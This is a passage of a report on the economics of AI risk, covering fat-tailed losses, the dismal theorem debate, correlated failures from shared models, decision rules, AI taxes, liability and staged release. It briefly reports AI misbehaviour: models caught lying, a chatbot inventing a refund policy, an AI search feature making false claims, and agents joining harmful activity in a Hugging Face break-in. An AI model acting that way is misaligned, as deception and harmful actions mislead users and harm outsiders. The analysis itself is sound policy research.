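| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Except in the last row, the calculation counts only people who are already alive, so it does not depend on the controversial idea that people today should make large sacrifices for trillions of possible descendants.

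Nobody knows the true values, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different ones, including initial risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, when the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In the main example, by Jones's approximation, the best level is zero if the initial risk is below about 0.33 percent.

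The average depends heavily on the ranges Jones chose. When he allowed the initial risk to be as high as 10 percent, average spending rose from 8.1 to 20.7 percent. No experiment supports his range for how well spending works either, and its effectiveness may be the hardest number to find. Doubling a research budget might double the useful research, or it might mostly raise salaries. The model is most useful for showing which facts would change the decision, though it cannot provide them.

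*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, reaches an even stronger conclusion about willingness to pay. It finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even under the low risk estimates it attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But this figure assumes that the payments would make a good outcome certain, so it measures the value of complete safety. Jones's figures are a better guide to a budget because they allow for the possibility that much of the spending would not improve safety.

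### Which method suits which harm?

The best method depends mainly on how often the harm occurs. The ransomware model predicts about 128 successful attacks a year without AI. If police counted 400, the researchers would know within a year to revise it. An insurer could also use such counts to set a price. By contrast, the next decade will probably pass without an AI catastrophe whether the true chance is 0.1, 1 or 5 percent, so forecasters would learn little about which of them was right.

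| Method | Frequent, smaller harms | Rare, very large harms | A use nobody has thought of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk register | Too coarse to measure them | Useful for preparation, but can leave out the extremes | Missing until someone adds it |
| Expert survey or panel | Less reliable than good loss records | Often the only source of a probability | Can count towards a broadly worded outcome |
| Scenario model | The best choice when records exist | Weak, because there is little data on extreme losses | Missing, because someone must first describe the steps |
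| Trial with and without AI | Good for tasks that many people can complete | Can test some of the steps | Missing, because researchers choose the task |
| Capability test | Shows only one part of the risk | Can give early warning that a step has become possible | May reveal an ability that the use would need |
| Economic model | Can compare the cost of prevention with known losses | Turns a probability into a budget | Included only if the probability allows for it |

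For rare, large harms, these methods work better together than alone. A capability test can show that an AI can complete a step that used to stop most criminals. A trial can then show whether ordinary people can use the AI to complete that step, and a scenario model can combine the result with the number of likely attackers and the losses they could cause. Experts still have to estimate any missing numbers, but a claim about how many gangs would use a tool is easier to judge than one about the fate of humanity.

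Combining the methods does not solve the problem of uses that nobody has imagined. Checklists help somewhat. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) compiled a long catalogue of ways in which general-purpose AI can create risks, so that safety engineers are less likely to overlook one. They warn that neither the catalogue nor anything derived from it is exhaustive.

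A survey can include unknown uses by asking about the outcome instead of the cause. A researcher who gives a 5 percent chance of human extinction from AI may attribute some of that 5 percent to causes that nobody has described. The estimate might justify spending on safety in general, but a safety engineer could not use it to decide what to test, nor could a hospital use it to decide what to defend against.

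Planners can also start from the consequences of a disaster, whatever its cause. The UK government prepares for effects that many disasters share, such as the loss of essential services. A hospital with a generator and paper copies of its most important records can keep treating patients after a storm, a software fault or an unforeseen kind of AI-assisted attack.

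## Why do the estimates run from minor to catastrophic?

Suppose a government's analysts are estimating how much harm general-purpose AI will do to outsiders next year, and they consider three outcomes: minor harm costing $10 billion, serious harm costing $500 billion and a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. Their only real disagreement is about the chance of the catastrophe.

| Minor ($10bn) | Serious ($500bn) | Catastrophe ($100tn) | Expected loss | Share due to the catastrophe |
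|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90.09% | 9.9% | 0.01% | $69 billion | 15% |
| 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | $158.5 billion | 63% |
| 89.1% | 9.9% | 1% | $1,058 billion | 94% |

The middle row comes from multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results:

*0.9 × $10bn + 0.099 × $500bn + 0.001 × $100,000bn = $158.5bn*

The estimates depend mainly on the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure. Better data on everyday harms would hardly narrow the range. If the analysts halved the chance they assign to serious harm, the middle estimate would fall by only 15 percent.

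### Fat tails

Losses can be any size, so the expected loss depends on how quickly the probability falls as losses grow. If it falls exponentially or faster, the distribution has a thin tail. Adult height is an example, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average. If the probability falls more slowly than exponentially, the distribution has a fat tail, and a single event can cause more loss than all the others combined.

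Suppose every loss is at least $1 billion, and the chance of a loss above $*x* billion is *x⁻ᵃ*. A smaller *a* means a fatter tail. The table shows how much losses of each size add to the expected loss.

| Size of loss | *a* = 2 | *a* = 1.2 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1–10 billion | $1.80bn | $2.21bn | $2.30bn |
| $10–100 billion | $0.18bn | $1.40bn | $2.30bn |
| $100 billion–1 trillion | $0.02bn | $0.88bn | $2.30bn |
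| $1–10 trillion | $0.002bn | $0.56bn | $2.30bn |
| All losses, with no upper limit | $2bn | $6bn | Infinite |

All three tails are fat, but a planner can treat them differently. When *a* is 2, ignoring every loss above $100 billion would miss only 1 percent of the expected loss. When *a* is 1.2, losses above $1 trillion occur about once in 4,000 cases but make up a quarter of the expected loss. When *a* is 1, each row adds as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit.

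Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, illustrates the difference with a rule about building near an earthquake fault. A planner who considers only earthquakes with at least a 1 percent chance each year might keep buildings 100 metres away. Considering rarer earthquakes often hardly changes the distance. In the extreme case, which Nordhaus calls strong tail dominance, the distance keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, and there is no best rule.

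### The dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman argued that ignorance alone can produce a fat tail. His argument applies beyond climate change. Suppose economists use a limited number of observations to estimate how far future living standards might stray from their expected path. If they knew the true spread, they might use a normal distribution, which has thin tails. But they have to estimate the spread, so it could be larger than it looks. Averaging over all the possible spreads gives a Student's *t* distribution, which has fat tails.

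The normal and *t* distributions differ much more in the tails than near the average. Under a normal distribution, the chance that an outcome falls below the average by more than five times the spread is about 1 in 3.5 million. Under a *t* distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which corresponds to a small sample, it is about 1 in 3,700.

Weitzman combined this with the idea that people value extra income more when they are poor. He asked how much people would give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future:

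*price = β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy*

Here *y* is the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, and *f(y)* describes how likely each value is. The number *η* measures aversion to risk, and *β* is the weight people give to the future. As future consumption falls towards zero, the exponential term grows faster than a fat-tailed *f(y)* shrinks, so the price is infinite.

Weitzman did not think people should pay an infinite price, so he set a floor below which consumption could not fall, based on how much a society would pay to avoid its own destruction. If *η* is 2 and that amount is 100 times annual consumption per person, the floor is 1 percent of today's consumption; if the amount is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1 percent. Under the dismal theorem, the price grows without limit as this amount does. The floor therefore makes the price finite, but the price then depends on an amount that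 nobody knows how to choose.

The opening example has the same weakness. Its worst loss is $100 trillion. If the catastrophe instead killed all 8 billion people, and each death counted as $10 million, the loss would be $80 quadrillion. With the probability of catastrophe still at 0.1 percent, the expected loss would rise from $158.5 billion to about $80 trillion.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that Weitzman had made an important point but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His 2010 paper simplifies those conditions. If the probability of very low consumption *c* is proportional to *cᵏ*, the infinity appears only when risk aversion is at least *k* + 1. Nordhaus estimated *k* at about 2.3 to 4.5, using falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and a second set of economic disasters. If *k* is 3, risk aversion would have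 to be at least 4, while Weitzman considered 2 plausible.

Nordhaus also objected that the theory would require humanity to pay even $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of a collision. He added that a terrible outcome should not affect the choice between policies if none of them can prevent it. He concluded that nobody had yet found a real case of strong tail dominance, though he included "robotic enslavement" in his list of other events that deserve attention.

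In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman answered that Nordhaus's results were fragile too. Economists have little evidence about the damage from extreme warming, so they extend a formula chosen for mild warming. Another plausible formula could justify much deeper cuts in emissions, even without uncertainty about the climate.

Nordhaus is right that a fat tail does not by itself make the expected loss from AI infinite, so a government can still compare costs and benefits. But he could estimate the tail from decades of wars and depressions, and AI has no comparable record. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) shows mathematically how sudden jumps in an AI system's behaviour could produce fat-tailed outcomes, but cautions that the distribution of catastrophes does not automatically follow from the distribution of the system's parameters.

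Public evidence is limited. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that incidents per use are becoming rarer while the largest losses are growing. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, a Minnesota solar company sued Google over false statements by its AI search feature, which, according to the paper, lost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. These cases are consistent with the tail of the loss distribution getting fatter, but two cases are too few to establish that.

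### Abilities, adoption and defences

People who disagree about the chance of a catastrophe usually disagree about something more specific, such as how capable AI will become. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. A forecaster who expects a slowdown is mostly estimating the harm from systems much like today's, while one who expects dramatic acceleration has to consider systems that nobody has tested.

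Estimates also depend on how fast AI spreads. Bengio and colleagues report that people have adopted it faster than they adopted the personal computer, though adoption is probably still below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But it is much easier for a person to download a chatbot than for a hospital to reorganize around one. Slow adoption by hospitals, banks and power companies would give them time to find problems before they became widespread. It would protect less against deliberate attacks, because a criminal gang can start using a new model the day it comes out.

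The damage also depends on how quickly defenders adapt. Suppose AI triples the number of attempted break-ins. If defenders use AI to cut the success rate from 6 to 2 percent, the number of successful break-ins stays the same, but if that takes them two years, there will be three times as many in the meantime. Defenders acted within hours in the PHP emergency of October 2026, but many organisations had to close their websites to do so.

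### When many users share one model

Correlated failure, in which many systems fail together, can make extreme losses more likely even when each system's risk is small. If 1,000 banks each have a 1 percent chance a year of an AI failure that costs $100 million, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. If the failures are independent, about ten banks will have one in a typical year, and the chance of more than 30 failures is below one in a million. If all the banks use the same model and a single flaw would disable them together, the expected loss is still $1 billion, but it comes from a 1 percent chance a year of losing $100 billion. The actual loss would probably be higher, because customers could not switch to a bank that still worked.

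Each bank may have a good reason to choose the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to every organisation that uses it and still leave society worse off than a mixture of less accurate but independent judgements. A bank that adopts the most popular model creates a risk externality, because it makes a simultaneous failure more likely for everyone else and the model's price does not reflect that added risk.

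Using models from different companies helps less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

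The prediction-market experiment in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) shows how quickly correlation reduces the value of extra opinions. If *n* forecasters' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth this many independent forecasters:

*n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

Ten agents running on the same model had an average correlation of 0.679, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Mixing different models lowered the correlation to 0.396 but raised the equivalent number of independent forecasters only to 2.2. The ten-agent market was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2 percent.

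*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Some of the answers to those questions may have leaked into the models' training data, which could affect the figures.

Multiple-choice questions and forecasts are very different from a failure at a bank or a hospital, but correlated errors can affect outsiders directly. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

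Some evidence also suggests that careful selection can reduce the problem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how differently 38 models wrote their answers to open-ended questions. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups. The improvement was modest, and the researchers did not test agents that use tools. They also point to the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents took part in harmful activity and few refused.

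Financial regulators are already concerned about shared technology. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) describes European Central Bank research, published in November, which found that firms could face common risks even if they used the same AI for different tasks. *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) warned about the risks of frontier AI on behalf of the Financial Stability Board, an international watchdog. The letter urged firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms", according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026).

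One clear safety advantage of sharing a model is that a provider that finds a flaw can correct it for all its customers at once, whereas 1,000 separate models might each need a repair. The overall effect of sharing on risk depends on whether the provider usually finds flaws before they cause damage.

### What counts as AI's contribution

Two analysts can agree on every fact and still report different risks. Suppose the chance of a major biological attack in the next decade is 1 percent without AI and 1.5 percent with it, and that any attacker would use AI if it were available. One analyst counts every attack involving AI and reports 1.5 percent. The other counts only the risk that AI adds, known as the marginal risk, and reports half a percentage point. The larger figure helps a health service decide how many vaccines to store, while the smaller one is more useful for deciding whether to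 restrict AI.

An analyst who also subtracted the disasters that AI prevents would report a lower figure, possibly even a negative one.

### The positions in their holders' own terms

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, are among the best-known scientists who take the possibility of catastrophe seriously. In May 2023, both signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In his more measured foreword to the 2026 safety report, Bengio calls the challenges "daunting" but says that working with the other experts left him hopeful.

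*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) sets out the reasoning behind this concern. It considers what could go wrong before anything has, and describes how small incidents could escalate. It counts permanent dystopia, as well as extinction, as an existential catastrophe. Some who share this concern see early signs in current models. *Prospect* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher: "We’re catching our AIs lying".

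This group's estimates should fall if there is a lasting slowdown in AI progress, or strong evidence that developers can detect and prevent deception in models far more capable than today's. A few more years without a disaster should lower them less, because the group mainly fears systems that do not exist yet.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead put AI in the same category as electricity and the internet, which are important but still "normal" technologies. They reject treating AI as a separate species that may become superintelligent and act largely on its own.

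In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position for a period of faster progress. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will limit how fast it changes society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They do not treat such obstacles as permanent, and want researchers to ask whether trials can safely become faster. They also argue that society has neglected resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm.

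Many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will automate AI research. Kapoor and colleagues test this assumption by asking AI agents to do open-ended research and having experts review the papers. The reviewers rejected the first ones. The researchers plan to repeat the test with better models, and a run of accepted papers would be an early warning that their view was wrong. Evidence that banks and hospitals had handed critical work to AI within months would also count against it.

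These two camps differ mainly in how they extend the same evidence to more capable systems. People from both worked on the 2026 safety report that Bengio chaired. Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani helped to write it, and Hinton and Narayanan were senior advisers.

Others, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, think the fears are overblown. The linguist Emily Bender questions the subject of the debate itself, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She also argues that scientists who speak of thinking machines draw on the public's familiarity with science fiction. She writes that grouping chess programs, translation software and chatbots together makes them look like one machine that can do everything.

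Bender's argument is a good reason to distrust a single figure for "AI risk". It is weaker for general-purpose models, because one such model can translate, write software and solve mathematical problems. It also does not show that any particular system is low-risk. Sceptics who accept this last point should respond to evidence about specific systems, such as repeated large losses that investigators can trace to a model's actions outside a test.

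### Deciding without agreed probabilities

Governments have to act before these groups agree. Suppose a government can allow unrestricted release of a new model, require release to small groups of users first (staged release), or ban it. Unrestricted release brings $300 billion in benefits if all goes well and a $100 trillion loss in a catastrophe. Staged release brings $200 billion in benefits and limits the loss to $10 trillion. A ban brings neither benefits nor losses. The table shows the expected result in billions of dollars for three probabilities of catastrophe. These numbers are also invented.

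| Policy | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted release | **290** | **200** | −703 | −100,000 |
| Staged release | 199 | 190 | **98** | −10,000 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Under the expected value rule, the government chooses the policy with the highest average result. That means unrestricted release if the chance of catastrophe is below about 0.11 percent, staged release if it is between 0.11 and 2 percent, and a ban above that. The rule makes trade-offs explicit and works well when good records exist. Its main weakness is that the government has to supply a probability that experts dispute. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms are hard to express in money.

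People who agree on the probability of extinction could still disagree about how much risk to accept. *The Economics of p(doom)* calculates how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth from AI. In one case, with growth of 30 percent a year and fairly strong aversion to risk, the limit is about 0.0028 percent, or 1 in 36,000. With weaker aversion, the limit is much higher.

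A strict precautionary rule compares only the worst outcomes and would favor the ban. It protects bystanders who never agreed to the risk, and it can be applied without estimating probabilities. But it gives a one-in-a-billion danger the same weight as a one-in-ten danger, and it ignores the harms and lost benefits of a ban, including any disasters that AI might have prevented.

A less strict version sets a maximum acceptable probability. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* considers a limit far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year for a particle collider that some people feared could cause a disaster. For a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people, even a 10⁻¹⁵ chance each year means only 0.000008 expected deaths a year. The paper concedes that such a limit may be too strict given the collider's scientific benefits, but points out that benefits can make a risk worth taking without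 making it negligible.

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, objects that regulators cannot prevent harms they cannot foresee. Howell argues that some harm is inevitable while society learns, so governments should concentrate on putting it right afterwards. This is reasonable for a wrongly rejected job application or a stolen payment, but it does not work for a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to pay compensation or nobody alive to receive it.

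Robust choice means choosing a policy that does reasonably well whichever estimate is right. In the table, staged release is never more than $91 billion worse than the best policy, while unrestricted release can be $801 billion worse and a ban $290 billion worse. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends prioritizing measures that are useful in many possible futures, along with cheap protection against the most severe ones. Keeping paper records in a hospital would be an example of both.

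However, the result can depend on which futures are included. If the government added a 10 percent chance of catastrophe to the table, staged release would lose an expected $820 billion and the ban would become the robust choice. Planners in climate and disaster policy often use these methods, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that their suitability for frontier AI remains largely untested.

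A government can keep its options open by preferring steps it can later reverse. It might begin with a staged release, decide in advance which test results would lead it to tighten or relax the limits, and check the results every few months. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators be able to act early and adjust quickly, because by the time they understand a system's effects, it may be too late to intervene.

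The main objection to this approach is that it only works if the warning comes in time. Weitzman raised the same doubt about climate policy, asking whether people could learn enough about extreme warming before it was too late to change course. With AI, the government may also lose the option to tighten its limits. It can withdraw access to a model that runs on the provider's computers, but not to one whose weights people have already downloaded.

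## Can taxes, liability or insurance make developers bear the cost?

A government that cannot determine how dangerous AI is could still try to make developers pay for the harm their models do to outsiders, and let them decide how careful to be. The provider in the earlier safety example spent too little because it expected to pay only 30 percent of an accident's cost. If it had expected to pay the full cost, it would have spent the amount that was best for society. Taxes, lawsuits and insurance premiums can all push a company toward that amount, and they work fairly well for factory smoke and car accidents. They work less well when nobody knows how likely the harm is, or when the harm could cost more than the company owns.

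### Taxing a developer who sees less danger than the regulator

Guerreiro and colleagues study a developer that can release a model to everyone at once or try it first on a limited number of users. In their model, harm to outsiders grows in proportion to the number of users. A larger release is more likely to reveal how harmful the model is. The developer expects less harm than the rest of society does.

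A simplified version with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Suppose 100 million people would each pay $20 a year for a model that either does no harm to outsiders or does them $300 of harm a year per user. The regulator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the model is harmful, and the developer thinks the chance is 5 percent, so they estimate the expected annual harm per user at $90 and $15 respectively.

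The regulator could wait and charge the developer $300 per user if the harm occurs. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that such a tax works perfectly when both sides agree about the risk. But this developer sees less risk than the regulator does. It expects to pay only $15 per user, so it expects to keep $5 of every $20 and releases the model to everyone. By the regulator's estimate, each of those sales costs society $70 more than it brings in.

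Alternatively, the regulator could charge the expected harm of $90 per user in advance. The developer would then lose $70 on every sale, so it would not choose a full release. It might still want a trial, because a good result would persuade the regulator to drop the tax the following year. Suppose the chance that a trial reveals whether the model is harmful is the square root of the share of users who take part, so that a trial with 1 percent of users has a 10 percent chance of finding out. The table uses the regulator's estimate of the risk and assumes that the model goes on sale in the second year only if the trial has shown it to be harmless.

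| Users in the first year | Chance of learning the truth | First-year result | Expected second-year gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 million | 10% | −$70m | $140m | **$70m** |
| 1.84 million | 14% | −$129m | $190m | $61m |
| 100 million | 100% | −$7,000m | $1,400m | −$5,600m |

The best trial has 1 million users. The developer prefers 1.84 million because it is 95 percent sure that the news will be good, and so overvalues the chance of finding out. A tax of $115 per user would reduce its trial to 1 million users. The right tax would be $100 for a developer who put the danger at 20 percent and $90 for one who agreed with the regulator. Because the regulator cannot see what a developer believes, every developer has a reason to claim the most pessimistic view and pay $90.

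Both taxes therefore fail, but the tax on actual harm does much worse in this example. It leads to a full release that costs society more than $5 billion, whereas the advance tax leads to a trial that is somewhat too large and costs society $9 million.

### A limited trial, then release or withdrawal

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether the expected harm is low enough for an immediate full release. If it is not, the regulator limits the number of trial users. After the trial, the regulator reviews the evidence and either approves the model for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it.

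In the example, the regulator would set the limit at 1 million users. Without a tax, any of the three developers would want to sell to more people than that, so all of them would run a trial of exactly the right size, and the regulator would not need to know what they believe. A steep enough tax could have the same effect, for instance by taking all the revenue of a developer who chose any other number, but it would then effectively be a limit.

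The rule still depends on the regulator's estimate of the chance of harm, which Guerreiro and colleagues also use to judge whether the outcome is good. If the developer was right that the chance was 5 percent, an immediate full release would have been worth $2.4 billion over the two years and the trial only $195 million. An overly fearful regulator can therefore waste about $2.2 billion in this example, compared with $5.7 billion for an overconfident developer.

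The second stage also requires a release that the developer can reverse, so for a model with public weights the rule becomes a single decision to permit or forbid the release. A trial also will not reveal every rare danger, especially if the developer picks careful organisations to take part.

Limited trials are already common elsewhere. In 2015, Britain's financial regulator introduced "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms test new products on a small number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the idea. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that people used to think it implausible that an AI company would hold back a product to learn about its risks. Anthropic did so in April 2026 with its Claude Mythos model, which it gave only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. However, Anthropic set those terms itself, and no regulator had the power to decide whether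 a wider release could follow.

### When a tax in advance is enough

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, is more favourable to taxes. In his model, researchers can improve either of two competing technologies, each of which may turn out to be harmful. Once people have used the technologies for a while, the government taxes each provider for the harm the government then expects its technology to cause. It pays no refund if the technology later proves harmless. Under some assumptions about how research produces results, this tax leads both researchers and customers to make the best choices for society.

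The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Gans's model, everyone agrees on the probability of harm, and the tax begins only after the first round of use has produced evidence. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, a tax can also lead to the right final decision, but it fails earlier, when an optimistic developer chooses how many people to include in the trial.

Gans's tax has to be unrestricted, which means the government must be able to tax harm it only suspects. He doubts this is politically practical. Suppose one model is known to cause $8 of harm per user, and a newer one has a 50 percent chance of causing the same harm. A tax on expected harm would be $8 per user for the old model and $4 for the new one. If the law allowed a tax only on proven harm, the new model would be untaxed, and customers would have too strong a reason to switch to it despite its uncertain harm.

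Under that restriction, Gans finds that making companies pay for damage afterwards works at least as well as a tax, because the new model's customers would know they might have to pay later. However, he assumes the harm is moderate enough that a much-improved version of the technology would still be worth having. When the harm is larger, he sees a stronger case for bans.

### Does waiting teach more than using?

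Trials and taxes both slow adoption, and economists disagree about whether that helps people learn about the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns as time passes, regardless of how many people use the technology. In their main example, there is a 20 percent chance that AI will lead to a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance, which falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40.

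In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, half of the sectors using AI can't go back to the old technology if a disaster strikes, so it is best to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and add others as confidence grows. Full adoption should take about 40 years if AI improves by 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old technology, and almost 60 years if AI improves by 3.8 percent. Adoption should be slower when AI improves faster because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

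Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, starts from the opposite assumption, that people discover harms only by using the technology. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 a year and has a 50 percent chance of causing damage of 25 a year. Results in the second year count for 90 percent as much as results in the first. If everyone adopts AI now, discovers whether it is harmful and can stop, the expected value is:

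*(10 − 0.5 × 25) + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = +2*

The first year is a bad bet, but it pays for itself with what people learn.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Adopt now, with the option to stop | +2 |
| Adopt now, with no way to stop | −4.75 |
| Wait a year while laboratory tests find any harm | +4.5 |
| Wait a year while laboratory tests find half of all harms | +1.1 |

Gans agrees that caution makes sense when adoption is hard to reverse, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people something. They differ on where the evidence comes from. If laboratory tests are excellent, waiting is the best choice in the table, but if they miss half of the harms, immediate adoption does better than waiting.

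Which assumption is more realistic depends on the harm. Laboratory tests are unlikely to show how nurses will use summaries of patient notes, and a hospital can stop using the summaries if they cause harm. Whether a model could help someone spread a disease should be tested in a laboratory, because learning the answer from use could kill many people.

Acemoglu and Lensman also show how much a government would have to know to set the right tax. As a share of a sector's output, the tax is:

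*tax = μλη(d − c) / (ρ − g)*

Here *μ* is the chance that AI is dangerous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The damage is *d* times the sector's output, of which firms bear *c* themselves. People discount the future at the rate *ρ*, and the technology improves at the rate *g*. Take a sector in which a disaster would cost four times its output and firms would bear half of that. With the values from the slower example, the tax is:

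*0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × (4 − 2) / (0.04 − 0.026) = 71 percent*

The tax depends heavily on the growth forecast. If AI improved by 3.8 percent a year instead of 2.6, the same formula would give a tax of 500 percent, which no firm could pay, so the tax would amount to a ban.

A single tax rate for the whole economy would require less information, but it could only delay adoption, not change which sectors adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI that spreads disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. The platforms might pay a uniform tax that makes more useful applications unprofitable. Banning AI from the most dangerous sectors until a set date would avoid this, if the regulator knew which sectors those were.

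### Taxes that governments could actually collect

Legislators have begun to propose AI taxes, mostly on things they can measure. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, report that Virginia has approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly has suggested that technology firms pay for a fund to support workers, infrastructure and environmental protection.

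Faivre and Cen give three reasons for such taxes: to discourage harmful activity, to share AI's gains and costs more fairly, and to pay for regulators. Taxes also have a practical advantage in the United States, where Congress can pass major tax bills with a simple majority, while most other bills may need 60 votes in the Senate.

An electricity tax suits the harm that data centres do to their neighbours, because utilities already meter the centres' power. In Ohio, one utility warned households that data centres were part of the reason their bills would rise, and the state now makes large data centres pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve. But an electricity tax is poorly suited to the dangers that come from what people do with a model, because answering a criminal's question takes no more electricity than answering a student's. A developer that ran thousands of extra safety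 tests would also pay more tax than one that ran none.

The same problem affects taxes on computing power or on the amount of text a model produces. Companies might also move their computers to a country with lower taxes. Faivre and Cen add that some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be unsuited to taxation because they violate people's rights. The case for an AI tax is stronger when its purpose is to raise money, because a government that wants to pay for inspectors doesn't need to know the exact cost of the harm they might prevent.

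### When the damage exceeds what the company owns

Guerreiro and colleagues observe that the United States leans towards liability, under which victims sue after the damage is done. Courts have a large advantage over tax offices because they can assess an actual loss instead of predicting one, but they cannot collect more than the defendant has. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

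Suppose a company owns $10 billion, and there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that its model causes an accident costing $100 billion. A safety programme would halve that chance for $20 million a year. It would prevent $50 million of expected harm, so society should want it. The company would lose at most the $10 billion it owns, so the programme saves it only:

*0.05% × $10 billion = $5 million*

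The programme would pay for itself only if the company owned more than $40 billion. A richer company might buy it and still face the same problem with a trillion-dollar accident. Liability may therefore be weakest for rare, enormous losses, which can make up most of the expected harm.

Taxes on actual harm are also weaker when a developer cannot pay them in full. Guerreiro and colleagues consider a developer that never pays more tax than it earns from sales. In the earlier example, the developer earns $20 from each user and would owe $300 if the model proved harmful. It would pay only the $20, so it could not lose money by releasing the model, even if it agreed with the regulator about the danger. The two-stage rule still works, because a limit on the number of users does not depend on what the developer can pay.

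### What should a developer have foreseen?

Most injury claims in American law rest on negligence. The victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the injury, and that a reasonable person would have foreseen that kind of injury. The last condition is hard to apply to general-purpose AI because nobody can list all its uses.

Whether an injury was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. A provider can foresee that somebody will use its model for fraud. It is less likely to foresee that a police officer will ask the model which of two witnesses is lying, and then arrest the wrong person. Almost every accident is foreseeable if the court asks only whether someone would rely on a wrong answer, but hardly any are if the provider must have foreseen details such as the officer and the witnesses.

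In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A lamp fell in, and an explosion that nobody could have expected badly burned a boy. Britain's House of Lords still allowed his claim, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them. By this reasoning, an AI provider could be liable without foreseeing exactly how an injury would happen, but a court could still excuse it from liability for a kind of injury that nobody had imagined.

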